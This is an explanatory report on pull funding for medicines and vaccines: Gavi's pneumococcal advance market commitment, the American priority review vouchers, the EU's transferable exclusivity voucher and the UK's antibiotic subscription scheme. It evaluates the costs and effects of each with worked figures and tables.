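The pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007 the WHO estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine, and signed the legal agreements in June 2009. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. The World Bank held the money and undertook to pay Gavi on schedule even if a donor paid late or defaulted, so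 companies did not have to rely on each donor to pay.

A vaccine against seven strains was already on sale in rich countries, but it lacked strains common in poor ones and did not meet the AMC's specification. Two newer vaccines qualified in 2010, one from GSK against ten strains and one from Pfizer against thirteen. Gambia and Rwanda, which had started with donated doses of the older vaccine in 2009, switched to a qualifying one in 2011.

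The companies agreed to sell their vaccines for no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. Gavi and the countries that used the vaccine paid this amount, called the tail price. The donors' fund added $3.50 a dose for the first doses, which brought the price to $7. Each company's share of the fund matched its share of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi expected poor countries to need. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, on the terms given in Gavi's *1st supply agreements*.

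| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund | 30 million ÷ 200 million | 15% |
| Top-up money | 15% × $1.5 billion | $225 million |
| Doses that earn the top-up | $225 million ÷ $3.50 | about 64 million |
| All doses over ten years | 30 million × 10 | 300 million |
| Average price per dose | $3.50 + ($225 million ÷ 300 million) | $4.25 |

At full supply, the company would sell its 64 million higher-priced doses in a little over two years. The top-up therefore doubled the company's income when it had a factory to pay for, but made up only 18% of the contract's total value.

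The promise to buy was much weaker than the promise about price. Gavi had to buy only 20% of the yearly quantity in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. A company contracted to supply 30 million doses a year, or 300 million in total, was therefore guaranteed sales of only 13.5 million. For the rest, it relied on Gavi's forecasts of demand. Volume guarantees were worth money to the companies. In 2013 Pfizer cut its tail price on all its remaining doses in return for Gavi's guarantee to pay for 80% of the quantity contracted up to 2015.

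UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought the vaccine on Gavi's behalf. Gavi and UNICEF held back part of the fund at each round of awards to attract new suppliers and lower prices.

| Company | Contracts signed | Doses promised per year | Top-up money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 2010, 2011, 2013 | 72 million | $540 million |
| Pfizer | 2010, 2011, 2013, 2018 | 93 million | $697.5 million |
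| Serum Institute of India | 2020 | 10 million | $75 million |
| Never awarded | | 25 million | $187.5 million |

Serum Institute, a large Indian vaccine maker, signed in June 2020 at a tail price of $2. Two days later, the donors moved the remaining money into a new COVID-19 fund (Usher 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*).

### Counting children and lives

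Purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 164 million in 2016, the highest figure of the decade. By 2020 they were down to 139 million, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021). The scheme was based on a need for 200 million doses a year, but orders never reached that level. India, the most populous eligible country, did not introduce the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states.

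Sixty of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine by the end of 2019. Kremer and colleagues say more than 150 million children were immunised, but Gavi had already counted 184 million by the end of 2018 and expected more than 225 million by the end of 2019.

The vaccine is usually estimated to have saved 700,000 lives. A modelling group set up by Gavi and the Gates Foundation produced this figure from estimates of how many children had received the vaccine and, for later years, forecasts of how many would. Gavi described the result as more than 700,000 future deaths that vaccination by 2020 would prevent. Many of the children had not yet reached the age at which they would have died. Later accounts, including that of Kremer and colleagues, refer to lives saved without this qualification.

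The evidence that the vaccine works is good. In Manhiça, a district of Mozambique, severe infections from the strains it covers fell by an estimated 94% after its introduction, and pneumonia visible on X-rays fell by 85%, although the monthly numbers of severe infections were small. But the AMC's founders had hoped to prevent seven million deaths by 2030. If countries kept vaccinating about 50 million children a year, and each child benefited as much as the modellers estimated, the total prevented by then would be roughly two million.

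Vaccines usually reach poor countries about ten years after rich ones. Gavi (2020) told its board that the delay for pneumococcal vaccines had been one year. That is correct for the newer vaccines, since GSK's went on sale in Europe in 2009 and Nicaragua introduced Pfizer's in December 2010. The delay was longer if measured from the launch of the older seven-strain vaccine.

### What would have happened without it

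The estimate of 700,000 compares a world with the vaccine to one without it. To judge the AMC, we would need to know how many children would have received the vaccine if Gavi had bought it in the ordinary way.

To estimate the AMC's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a severe form of diarrhoea and which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each year after a vaccine's first launch anywhere, they divided its coverage in Gavi's countries by its coverage worldwide. Coverage of pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. If it had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it by 2018. At three doses each and 0.063 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) saved per dose, that difference amounts to more than 12 million DALYs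 saved.

This evidence comes from two vaccines that differed in more than the way Gavi paid for them. Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the final report by independent evaluators, suggests that demand might have been high without an AMC because pneumococcal disease does so much harm. Officials in the countries that adopted the vaccine knew little about the AMC and did not give stable prices as a main reason for their decision. Even so, the evaluators found that countries had introduced the vaccine faster than three others, including rotavirus, and concluded that the AMC had probably sped up its use. Kremer and colleagues' paper did not go through ordinary peer review. *Unjournal Evals*, a post about signed evaluations of the paper, suggests further checks on how robust its estimates are.

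The AMC's effect on research is easier to judge, and it was small. Snyder told Statecraft that companies would probably have developed the newer vaccines anyway, to sell at high prices in rich countries. The evaluators found no evidence that the AMC sped up research on new vaccines, and the manufacturers they interviewed did not claim that it had. Serum Institute's vaccine arrived five years later than planned and had received substantial push funding.

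The AMC did more for manufacturing. GSK and Pfizer spent about $500 million on expanding production, some of which they had planned before the AMC began. Both also developed four-dose vials, which cut the cost per dose. The vials required new formulations and further clinical studies, and the evaluators gave the AMC much of the credit for them.

Kremer and colleagues argue that the AMC was worth having even if there was only a small chance that it got the vaccine to children sooner, since the vaccine saved a DALY for about $83 at the original prices. A rough calculation supports them up to a point. If the AMC was responsible for only a tenth of the gain they found over rotavirus vaccine, each DALY would have cost about $1,100, counting the $1.3 billion of top-ups and the tail price of the extra doses. This is below $1,638, the WHO's rule-of-thumb limit for a highly cost-effective programme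 in these countries. But if the donors could have saved a DALY elsewhere for $500, the AMC would have had to be responsible for about a quarter of the gain to match that.

### Was the price too high?

Critics objected that companies did not need so much money to supply a vaccine they had almost finished. The evaluators' figures give this objection some support, because the top-ups to GSK and Pfizer came to nearly two and a half times what the two companies spent on expanding production. Outsiders can't calculate the profit because the companies don't publish what a dose costs to make. The medical charity MSF called for a close review of the model in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) because donors were copying it for COVID-19 vaccines.

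Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest one at which a company would have taken part, which could be much higher than the cost of making a dose. Companies may have feared, for example, that a low price for Gavi would lead richer countries to demand the same. Poorer countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government $137.

They also argue that offering too little is worse than offering too much. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would have saved $1.50 a dose for other health programmes. But if the companies had refused the lower price, children would have lost the vaccine. The table shows how likely refusal must be for the higher price to be the better choice.

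| Cost of saving a DALY through other programmes | Risk of refusal at which $3.50 becomes the better offer |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The argument is strong if the donors would otherwise have spent the money on programmes that only just count as highly cost-effective. It is much weaker if they had very cheap ways of saving lives, because it then requires them to have believed that the chance of refusal was at least one in four.

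Later prices suggest that a lower price would have been enough. By 2019 Pfizer was charging $2.90 a dose for its four-dose vials and GSK was charging $3.05, although one of the two probably had much higher manufacturing costs. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted a lower price from the start. Gavi could not have known this in 2009, and cutting the top-up after the companies had invested would have been the hold-up that the AMC was meant to prevent.

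### Two companies, then three

Only GSK and Pfizer had suitable vaccines in late trials when the AMC began. According to Snyder, one of them had designed its production for rich countries with little attention to cost, which left only one company able to supply at a low price. The evaluators found that the AMC did little to make companies compete on price. The lowest tail price fell by only 60 cents in nine years, and then Serum Institute undercut it by 90 cents.

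Holding money back for newcomers contributed to a vaccine shortage in the first three or four years, and some countries had to postpone introducing the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues accept that awarding the whole fund sooner might have improved more children's health. They also think the reserve may have helped to attract Serum Institute, whose entry should lower prices in other countries, and in Gavi's countries after the contracts end. Even so, the money was held back for ten years before Serum Institute received 5% of the fund.

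The shortage later turned into a surplus. According to the evaluators, Gavi and UNICEF's forecasts were persistently too high, and manufacturers lost confidence in them after paying to store vaccine that nobody had ordered. This was a serious weakness because the scheme guaranteed so few purchases that a company's income depended on accurate forecasts.

### A product that is still far off

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. When a vaccine is in late trials, the funder can judge from the published results whether it will work. The main task is to get a large enough factory built, and the company's private knowledge is about its costs. When a vaccine has not yet been invented, the company knows more than the funder about the chance of success, and the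 reward has to pay for years of research that may fail.

Dividing the reward among several suppliers also does more harm when the product is still far from being developed. Suppose a fund offers $3 billion for a vaccine, and a company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of inventing it. If the first company to succeed gets the whole fund, the attempt is worth $300 million before costs. If the funder reserves two-thirds for later entrants, the attempt is worth $100 million, so the company may not try. The funder then has to offer a larger fund, or rely on one supplier and write a contract that penalises interruptions in supply.

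Asking countries to pay something also makes more sense when the product is years away, because a vaccine that meets the specification may be of little use by the time it exists. A malaria vaccine, for example, would be worth much less if genetic modification had wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. If a government will not pay even 20 cents a dose, the charge in the pneumococcal scheme, donors learn before spending their money that the vaccine may not be worth buying.

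Charging for the pneumococcal vaccine, whose requirements were already known, may have done more harm than good. Kremer and colleagues calculate that making it free would have been worth the money if that had raised the number of doses by 4.8%, even compared with other programmes that saved a DALY for $150. India's participation might have raised the number by 53%, so a 9% chance of bringing India in would have been enough.

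### Why malaria did not get one

The economists who first proposed AMCs had malaria in mind. In 2005 a working group at the Center for Global Development suggested one AMC for a product that was nearly ready and another for a distant one, but donors funded only the first kind. Snyder attributes this to the need for a pilot that could show success. A malaria AMC that doubled the chance of a vaccine from 10% to 20% would have been an excellent use of money, but it would still have looked like a failure four times out of five.

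Political incentives also favoured products close to completion. A company with a vaccine in late trials has a strong reason to lobby for an AMC, and for a specification that suits its own product, whereas a laboratory with an early idea has little to lobby with. A politician who backs a distant product may have left office before it arrives. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, so that quick successes help sustain support for the slower commitments.

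The Center for Global Development adds that AMCs are expensive and slow to design, and that few institutions can run them. The size of the sum can put people off even though donors pay only if somebody delivers. The Market Shaping Accelerator designed a $3.5 billion reward for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and estimated that each dollar spent would produce about $1,000 of benefit. It never tried to raise the money, because it thought the total was out of reach. Its director now proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would hold donors' money and arrange independent checks, as the World Bank and the assessment committee did for pneumococcal vaccine.

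Frontier, led by the payments company Stripe, applies the idea to removing carbon dioxide from the air. It began in 2022 with $925 million and now has $1.8 billion. It looks for methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years and could one day remove over half a billion tonnes a year for less than $100 a tonne. Unlike the pneumococcal fund, it has no fixed price and buys early from start-ups at whatever their methods cost now. At Snyder's example prices of $350 to $1,000 a tonne, $1.8 billion would buy about 2 million to 5 million tonnes. In a survey Frontier ran in 2023, 71% of the founders it had most recently bought from said its launch played a part in their decision to start a company, though their answers may have been biased because Frontier was their customer. Frontier also has no equivalent of Gavi, which kept buying vaccine at the tail price after the top-ups ran out. The Works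 in Progress article, by one of the people who launched Frontier, warns that the fund could be "a bridge to nowhere" unless governments create a lasting market for carbon removal.

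## Rewards carried on other medicines: priority review and exclusivity vouchers

Gavi's donors had to find $1.5 billion before promising it to vaccine makers. A legislature can promise a reward without raising any money if the reward is a legal privilege that companies will buy from one another. The United States gives the developer of an eligible drug a priority review voucher, which is a right to a faster review of another medicine. The European Union has chosen a transferable exclusivity voucher, which gives a medicine an extra year of protection from generics. In both cases the developer can use the voucher on one of its own medicines or sell it.

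No government budget shows what these vouchers cost, which makes them easier to pass into law than a fund like Gavi's. The American voucher takes up the regulator's staff time, and customers of the company that buys it start paying for the new medicine sooner. The European voucher makes patients and health systems wait longer for cheap copies of the medicine.

### What four months are worth

Three Duke University economists, Ridley, Grabowski and Moe, devised the American priority review voucher, which became law in September 2007 (Stefanakis, Robertson and colleagues, *Analysis of Neglected Tropical Disease Drug and Vaccine Development Pipelines*, 2012). Congress's auditors, the GAO, describe the rules in *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020). A company earns a voucher when the FDA approves its drug or vaccine for a listed tropical disease. The product must have a new active ingredient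 and be enough of an improvement to qualify for priority review itself.

The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. A voucher gives the shorter review to any medicine, even one that is no better than existing treatments, but it does not improve the chance of approval. Gilead used a voucher awarded for a leishmaniasis drug to speed up the review of an HIV pill, and Novo Nordisk used one awarded for a Chagas disease drug on a diabetes pill.

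Suppose a company expects sales of its new drug to peak at $1 billion a year. Its sales growth, costs and patent expiry follow the same pattern as the imaginary antibiotic's, and investors again want an 11% return. Using a voucher to launch four months early brings in all the profits four months sooner, which adds about $105 million to the drug's value on launch day. The patent still expires on the same date, so the company also gains four months of peak sales, worth about $82 million after discounting for the long wait. Allowing for a one-in-eight chance that the FDA rejects the drug, the voucher is worth about $164 million.

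If the drug's protection ran from the date of approval instead, an early launch would add no months of sales, and the voucher would be worth about $92 million. It could be worth much more to a company racing a competitor, and three companies told GAO that such a race was a reason to use one.

The last column of the table gives the peak sales a drug must reach for the buyer to break even, based on the first version of this example and including the FDA's extra fee of about $2.5 million.

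| Year of sale | Product that earned the voucher | Buyer | Price | Peak yearly sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Drug for a rare childhood metabolic disease | Sanofi | $67.5 million | $430 million |
| 2014 | Miltefosine, for leishmaniasis | Gilead | $125 million | $780 million |
| 2015 | Drug for a childhood cancer | AbbVie | $350 million | $2.1 billion |
| 2016 | Cholera vaccine for travellers | Gilead | $290 million | $1.8 billion |
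| 2017 | Drug for another childhood metabolic disease | Novartis | $130 million | $810 million |
| 2018 | Smallpox drug | Eli Lilly | $80 million | $500 million |
| 2019 | Drug for a childhood immune disorder | AstraZeneca | $95 million | $590 million |

Several of the companies and researchers that GAO interviewed worried that more vouchers would mean lower prices. A few vouchers can all go to companies with very high-selling drugs, but when many are for sale, some sellers have to accept what a company with a lower-selling drug will pay. Congress extended the scheme to rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to medicines for biological, chemical and nuclear emergencies in 2016. The FDA had awarded 31 vouchers by September 2019, only ten of them for tropical diseases. An unsigned tracker, *Priority Review Voucher Watch*, counted 106 by December 2025. More recent sales have brought about $100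 million each, according to *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026).

### Did the vouchers change research?

A voucher is worth far more to a company with a nearly finished drug than to one with only an idea. The table uses the costs and odds of the imaginary antibiotic and assumes that the company sells its voucher for $100 million when the drug is approved and earns nothing else.

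| When the company decides whether to go on | Expected cost still to come | Expected value of the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Before laboratory work | $22 million | $2 million |
| Before Phase 3 trials | $95 million | $44 million |
| Before applying to the regulator | $15 million | $78 million |

Even at the record price of $350 million, the voucher would cover only a third of the expected cost of a project that starts from scratch. A company that already has the trial results only needs to file an application, and the voucher is worth several times what that costs.

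Goh and colleagues found that about half of the 14 tropical disease vouchers the FDA awarded up to 2024 went to products that people in affected countries were already using. Benznidazole and nifurtimox, both for Chagas disease, had been in use for more than 45 years. The paper's abstract gives the median delay between first use or approval in an affected country and FDA approval as 8.7 years, but its results section gives 9.7. Both figures seem to cover only the older products, because seven of the 14 were approved in the United States before any other country.

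Outterson, one of the three authors, favours subscription payments, so he is not a neutral judge of vouchers. But the dates are public, and the paper also reports the programme's best case, Johnson & Johnson's bedaquiline. This new tuberculosis drug earned a voucher in 2012 and has since reached about 800,000 patients with resistant disease. The Gates Foundation and USAID also helped fund its development.

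Few studies have tested whether the vouchers caused new research. Jain, Hwang and colleagues (2017), whose work GAO reviewed, found no increase in tropical disease drugs entering human trials after 2007, and their share of all drugs in development fell slightly. The study counted only drugs starting Phase 1, so it would have missed any that a voucher kept in development after that point. FDA staff reported in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* (Kerr, Henry and Miller, 2018) that development had grown, but mainly for malaria and tuberculosis. Those diseases also receive much of the world's grant money for neglected diseases, so the growth may have had little to do with vouchers.

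The voucher for rare childhood diseases is easier to test because its effects can be compared with trends in rare adult diseases. Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) found that the programme did not raise the number of new drugs starting trials, but eligible drugs became more likely than drugs for rare adult diseases to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, and they moved through all three phases faster. This matches the prediction in the table above, although childhood and adult diseases may have differed in other ways over the same years.

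Companies describe a stronger effect than the studies found. All seven that GAO interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, and one called the voucher pivotal. They had all earned, bought or used vouchers, so they had a reason to speak well of the programme. *The Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher*, a 2017 defence of the programme, argues that shortening review by four months is valuable enough to pay for new tropical medicines. That is plausible for the last stages of development, but voucher prices of about $100 million seem too low to pay for developing a medicine from the beginning.

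### Miltefosine and moxidectin

The leishmaniasis drug miltefosine brought its owner a large reward for little new research. A WHO programme and the company Asta Medica began developing it against leishmaniasis in 1995, and India approved it in 2002. Paladin Labs bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008 and applied to the FDA in 2013, using existing studies. In early 2014 another company bought Paladin, and miltefosine passed to a new spin-off, Knight Therapeutics. The FDA approved the drug that March, and in November Knight sold the resulting priority review voucher to Gilead for $125 million, nearly 15 times what Paladin had paid for the drug.

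The law did not require Knight to make miltefosine cheaper or easier to get. A course costs about $48,000 at the American list price and $1.33 in Pakistan. Goh and colleagues report frequent shortages, minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules, and lapsed registrations in parts of Africa and Latin America. After the sale, Médecins Sans Frontières called on Congress to change the programme in *Congress Should Fix the Priority Review Voucher Program*, published in The Wall Street Journal. In *US incentive scheme for neglected diseases*, Doshi (2014) found little sign of innovation after nearly seven years.

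In June 2018 the FDA approved moxidectin for river blindness, the drug's first approval for human use anywhere, and gave a priority review voucher to the non-profit that had applied, Medicines Development for Global Health. Novo Nordisk had bought the voucher by May 2019 for an undisclosed price. GAO reports that one small non-profit relied entirely on its voucher money to get its drug to the people who needed it. GAO does not name the organisation, but Medicines Development for Global Health was the only non-profit among the seven developers it interviewed.

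Without the voucher, moxidectin might have stayed a veterinary drug. It is still not on the WHO's list of essential medicines, which many countries use to decide which medicines to buy.

Both owners received the same right, because the voucher depends on FDA approval and not on how much the research cost or who gets the drug. Researchers and companies suggested to GAO that Congress could limit vouchers to medicines that are new to the whole world, limit them to developers who need the money, or require a plan for supplying patients. Three of the groups GAO consulted doubted that the FDA had the staff or legal power to enforce such plans. One company warned that requiring approval in the United States first would delay a drug's arrival in the countries that most need it.

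Goh and colleagues would prefer that Congress repeal the tropical disease voucher. If Congress keeps it, they want the voucher to depend on fair prices and on registration in countries where the disease is common. These conditions would have helped with miltefosine, but companies can't control every obstacle to treatment. The FDA approved benznidazole in 2017 for Chagas disease, which infects about 300,000 people in the United States. The number of Americans obtaining the drug rose only from under five a month to 13, because doctors lacked clear guidelines and uninsured patients faced high bills.

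### Children's diseases and the regulator's workload

Vouchers for rare childhood diseases soon outnumbered the tropical ones. The FDA had awarded six by the end of 2015, and a GAO audit found that all six were for drugs in development before the programme began. Pink Sheet's *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized* (2016) reported that the FDA opposed renewing the programme. By April 2019, the FDA had told GAO that it had no position.

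The tropical programme is permanent, but the childhood one had an end date. Under the law in 2020, a drug needed an official rare disease designation by September 2020 and approval by September 2022 to earn a voucher. The programme outlasted those dates, and the voucher tracker still listed it in December 2025. A short deadline weakens the incentive for new research even if lawmakers usually extend it. The imaginary antibiotic took ten years to develop, so a company starting in the laboratory would have to count on several renewals, while one already running Phase 3 trials could expect to finish in time.

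The FDA's objection was mainly about its staff. A voucher obliges it to review within six months a medicine it does not consider urgent, with only 90 days' notice. It cannot predict whether the next voucher will be used for a migraine drug or an HIV drug, so it cannot hire the right specialists beforehand. More than 11 of its offices do some work on the programmes, and the agency says this work can pull staff away from public health priorities.

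Defenders of the vouchers point to the fees companies pay to use them. The FDA had collected almost $44 million for the 16 vouchers used by September 2019, but it does not track what voucher reviews cost, so it is unclear whether the fees cover them. The FDA also cannot use the fees to add experienced reviewers within 90 days. Still, delays to other drugs were probably limited, because voucher reviews made up less than 1% of the FDA's total in every year from 2011 to 2018. The strain could be larger now that the FDA has awarded many more vouchers.

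### Europe's extra year

The European voucher received its final approval in Strasbourg on 25 November 2026, without a vote. The EU's governments and Parliament had agreed on the text in December 2025, and the governments formally adopted it in September, according to Mondaq. Parliament's President then announced that the pharmaceutical package counted as approved on the basis of that agreement, according to Parliament's Finnish press release, *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026). ABC Color's *El PE aprueba hasta doce años de exclusividad de las patentes* (2026) mistakenly reported a large majority for the package; the 592 votes in favour were for a separate law on critical medicines. The package takes effect 20 days after publication in the EU's official journal, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*.

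Under the new rules, a medicine gets eight years of data protection, during which makers of generic copies cannot use the original company's trial results to win approval. It then gets one year of market protection, during which they cannot sell their copies. Medicines that meet extra conditions can get a total of 11 years of protection. The voucher adds a year of data protection, for a possible total of 12.

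To get the voucher, a company must develop a priority antimicrobial, show that it can supply the EU, disclose any direct funding for the research, and apply to the European regulator no more than 180 days after applying anywhere else. It can then use the extra year for the antimicrobial or another medicine with EU-wide approval, or sell the voucher once.

The holder must use the voucher in the fifth or sixth year of the other medicine's data protection, which gives generic companies several years' warning. The scheme ends after the EU has awarded five vouchers or after 15 years, whichever comes first.

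To limit the cost, the law excludes any medicine whose yearly EU sales exceeded €490 million in any of its first four years, but the extra year of protection comes much later. The table shows two hypothetical medicines, each with nine years of ordinary protection, so the voucher would extend protection to year ten.

| | Slow starter | Fast starter |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in years 1 to 4 | €100m, €200m, €320m, €450m | €300m, €500m, €550m, €550m |
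| Sales in year 10 | €1,000m | €400m |
| Can it use a voucher? | Yes | No |

Here the rule excludes the medicine that would have cost health systems less to protect. Real medicines whose sales rise quickly will often keep selling well, so the limit probably excludes many of the most expensive cases. But it does not cap the cost of the rest, and companies whose medicines are still growing will be willing to pay the most for a voucher.

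### What the extra year costs

If generics would have halved what health systems spend on the slow starter, keeping them out for year ten costs those systems €500 million. The company would have to buy the voucher about four and a half years earlier. With capital at 11% a year, it would then pay no more than about €310 million, even if it kept the whole €500 million as profit. Governments that borrow at 3% would value the same cost at about €440 million at the time of purchase, so at least €130 million of what they give up would not reach the antibiotic's developer.

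The developer would probably receive less than €310 million, because the winning bidder only has to offer slightly more than the second-highest bidder. Five vouchers on medicines like this one would cost health systems €2.5 billion over the life of the scheme. The actual figure will vary between countries and depends on which medicines the buyers choose and how quickly generic prices fall. Mondaq notes that the delay to generics could have a significant effect on national spending on medicines. Patients who pay part of the price themselves would share the cost, and most of them would not need the antibiotic.

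Defenders argue that Europe has to pay for new antibiotics somehow, and that a voucher rewards the developer without giving it a reason to sell more of the drug. A voucher also avoids the hold-up problem, since no ministry has to approve a payment each year and the right is hard to take back after the company has spent its money. Dolors Montserrat, who steered part of the package through Parliament, told reporters that the package balanced research against patients' access and the health of national budgets, according to ABC Color. The cap of five vouchers also limits the harm if the scheme works poorly.

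A company that joins a project later needs a smaller reward. A voucher alone would have to sell for about $930 million to make the hypothetical antibiotic worth developing. If grants had paid for everything up to the end of Phase 1, about $250 million would be enough to bring in investors for the remaining trials. The European voucher could plausibly sell for that, so it may work best for antibiotics that push funding has already brought into human trials. Developers will have to disclose how much public money they received, but a company with large grants earns the same extra year as one with none.

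The voucher is a weak guarantee of supply. According to Mondaq, the Commission can revoke it if the company fails to deliver the antibiotic that a country has ordered, but only until the company sells the voucher, and a small company in Achaogen's position would want to sell at once. Parliament had asked for a stronger guarantee, but the final text instead adds an option for countries to buy antibiotics jointly by subscription, which would give the company a continuing reason to keep its product available.

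## Paying for access instead of sales: antibiotic subscriptions

The EU's new law gives antibiotic developers a voucher and lets countries buy antibiotics jointly by subscription. Under a subscription, the buyer, usually a government or a national health service, pays the same yearly fee however many patients receive the drug.

Health economists call this delinkage because it breaks the link between what a company earns and how much it sells. A company can earn as much from an antibiotic that hospitals keep in reserve as from one they use every day, so it has no reason to press doctors to prescribe more.

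### Full and partial delinkage

Full delinkage makes the company's income independent of how much of the drug is used, while partial delinkage leaves some income tied to use. The table uses invented numbers for one country and a drug that normally costs £2,500 a course.

| How the buyer pays | Income from 500 patients | Income from 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sales | £1.25 million | £5 million |
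| Fixed fee of £10 million (full delinkage) | £10 million | £10 million |
| Fixed fee of £8 million plus £1,000 a course (partial) | £8.5 million | £10 million |
| Ordinary sales, topped up to at least £4 million (partial) | £4 million | £5 million |

With the top-up, the company gains nothing from extra sales until it has sold 1,600 courses, whereas with a fee plus a payment per course it gains from every sale.

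Under full delinkage, each extra course costs the company money to make and brings in no revenue, so the company would earn most by supplying as little as it can. The contract therefore has to require supply and penalise failure to deliver. Partial delinkage leaves the company a reason to fill orders, but also some reason to promote the drug.

A fixed fee can also change how hospitals behave. In 2016 Australia agreed to pay AUD$1.2 billion over five years for unlimited hepatitis C drugs. Treating another patient then added nothing to the drug bill, and many more people got treatment. Wider use was the aim in Australia, but it would be a mistake with an antibiotic that doctors should hold in reserve.

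A market entry reward pays a company after approval, in one sum or several, for having developed a drug, while a subscription pays it to keep the drug available. The imaginary antibiotic needs about $930 million at launch, on top of its ordinary sales, to be worth developing. A funder could pay that at once or pay about $150 million a year for ten years, which investors who want an 11% return would value equally. For a government that borrows at 3%, the yearly payments cost the equivalent of about $1.3 billion at launch, about $370 million more than the single sum.

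In return, the government can stop paying if the company stops supplying the drug or bacteria become resistant to it. The extra cost also shrinks if investors trust the contract enough to accept a lower return. At 6%, the yearly fee falls to about $123 million, and the yearly payments cost the government only about $130 million more than the single sum.

### The British pilot

The UK was the first country to pay for antibiotics by full subscription. In its 2019 plan against antimicrobial resistance, the government promised to test a new way of paying. It held two competitions. The first was for an antibiotic launched in the UK between 2017 and 2019, and Pfizer won it, according to NHS England's *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England* (2022). The second was for a newer drug, and the Japanese company Shionogi won it.

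Pfizer's drug was ceftazidime–avibactam (brand name Zavicefta) and Shionogi's was cefiderocol (Fetcroja). Both treat severe infections with resistant Gram-negative bacteria. Shionogi's contract ran from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2025, according to NHS England's *Provision of a New Antimicrobial to the NHS in England* (2022).

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their price, estimated the value of each drug before the NHS negotiated a fee. It normally measures value in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Counting only the benefit to patients who take an antibiotic misses much of its value. A drug that works when others fail also slows the spread of resistant infections, makes surgery and chemotherapy safer, and provides insurance against an outbreak. BioCentury's *U.K.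 paying for two antibiotics in world first subscription model* (2022) reported that NICE's calculation included far more than the drugs' direct health benefits.

The NHS capped the fees. Pink Sheet's *Companies Could Get £20m Under Expanded UK Payment Model* put the yearly payment at £10 million. About 1,700 patients a year were eligible for the two drugs, according to The Pharmacist. If both companies received that amount, the NHS was paying nearly £12,000 a year for each eligible patient. The fees also paid for having the drugs ready if resistant infections became more common, though they look expensive as a price for treatment alone.

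### Seventeen criteria instead of a model

The NHS dropped the full valuation for the permanent scheme, which opened in August 2024. NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* calls the replacement "more pragmatic". The full valuation had taken NICE about 16 months, from choosing the two pilot drugs in December 2020 to publishing its guidance in April 2022. Many of the benefits NICE was trying to count are also hard to measure for a drug that few people have used.

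A panel of experts now scores each drug on 17 criteria in three groups: how well the drug meets an unmet need, its pharmacological advantages, and its benefit to the health system. Activity against the WHO's priority bacteria has the largest weight (12.2%) and stability in storage the smallest (2.7%), according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about the NHS antibiotic subscription model*. The total score puts the drug into one of four bands, and a drug that scores less than half the maximum gets no contract.

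The first contract lasts three years. The NHS can then extend it until the drug's legal protection from copies ends, up to a total of 16 years, according to NHS England's *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England* (2024). The last three columns show what the fees would be worth at the start of the contract to investors who want an 11% return, assuming the company has no costs.

| Score | Yearly fee, England | Worth if it lasts 3 years | Worth if it lasts 10 years | Worth if it lasts 16 years |
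|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million | £51 million | £124 million | £155 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million | £39 million | £93 million | £117 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million | £26 million | £62 million | £78 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million | £13 million | £31 million | £39 million |

The payment steps between bands are large compared with the weight of some criteria. A drug that scored 78% overall with no points for storage could gain £5 million a year in England by scoring full marks for storage.

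Hospitals still pay an invoice price for each course they order. The NHS bases it on the prices of similar drugs and aims to set it low enough that doctors use the drug when they should, but high enough that they don't use it casually. This avoids the increase in use that Australia wanted for its hepatitis drugs.

NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* requires companies, in return, to guarantee supply and not to tie the pay of their sales staff to sales of the antibiotic. They must tell the NHS how they plan to promote the drug, and an independent assessor must confirm that their factories meet standards meant to keep antibiotics out of the environment, where they encourage resistance. The NHS can move a drug to a different band during the contract if its value changes, or end the contract.

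### Two years without a winner

The NHS expected the new process to be simple, with contracts signed six to eight months after the advertisement. Applications closed on 12 September 2024, and contracts were due to start on 1 April 2026. But in June 2026 the panel was still assessing the drugs. Sharon Hodgson, a health minister, told Parliament that awards were likely in November and that contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026).

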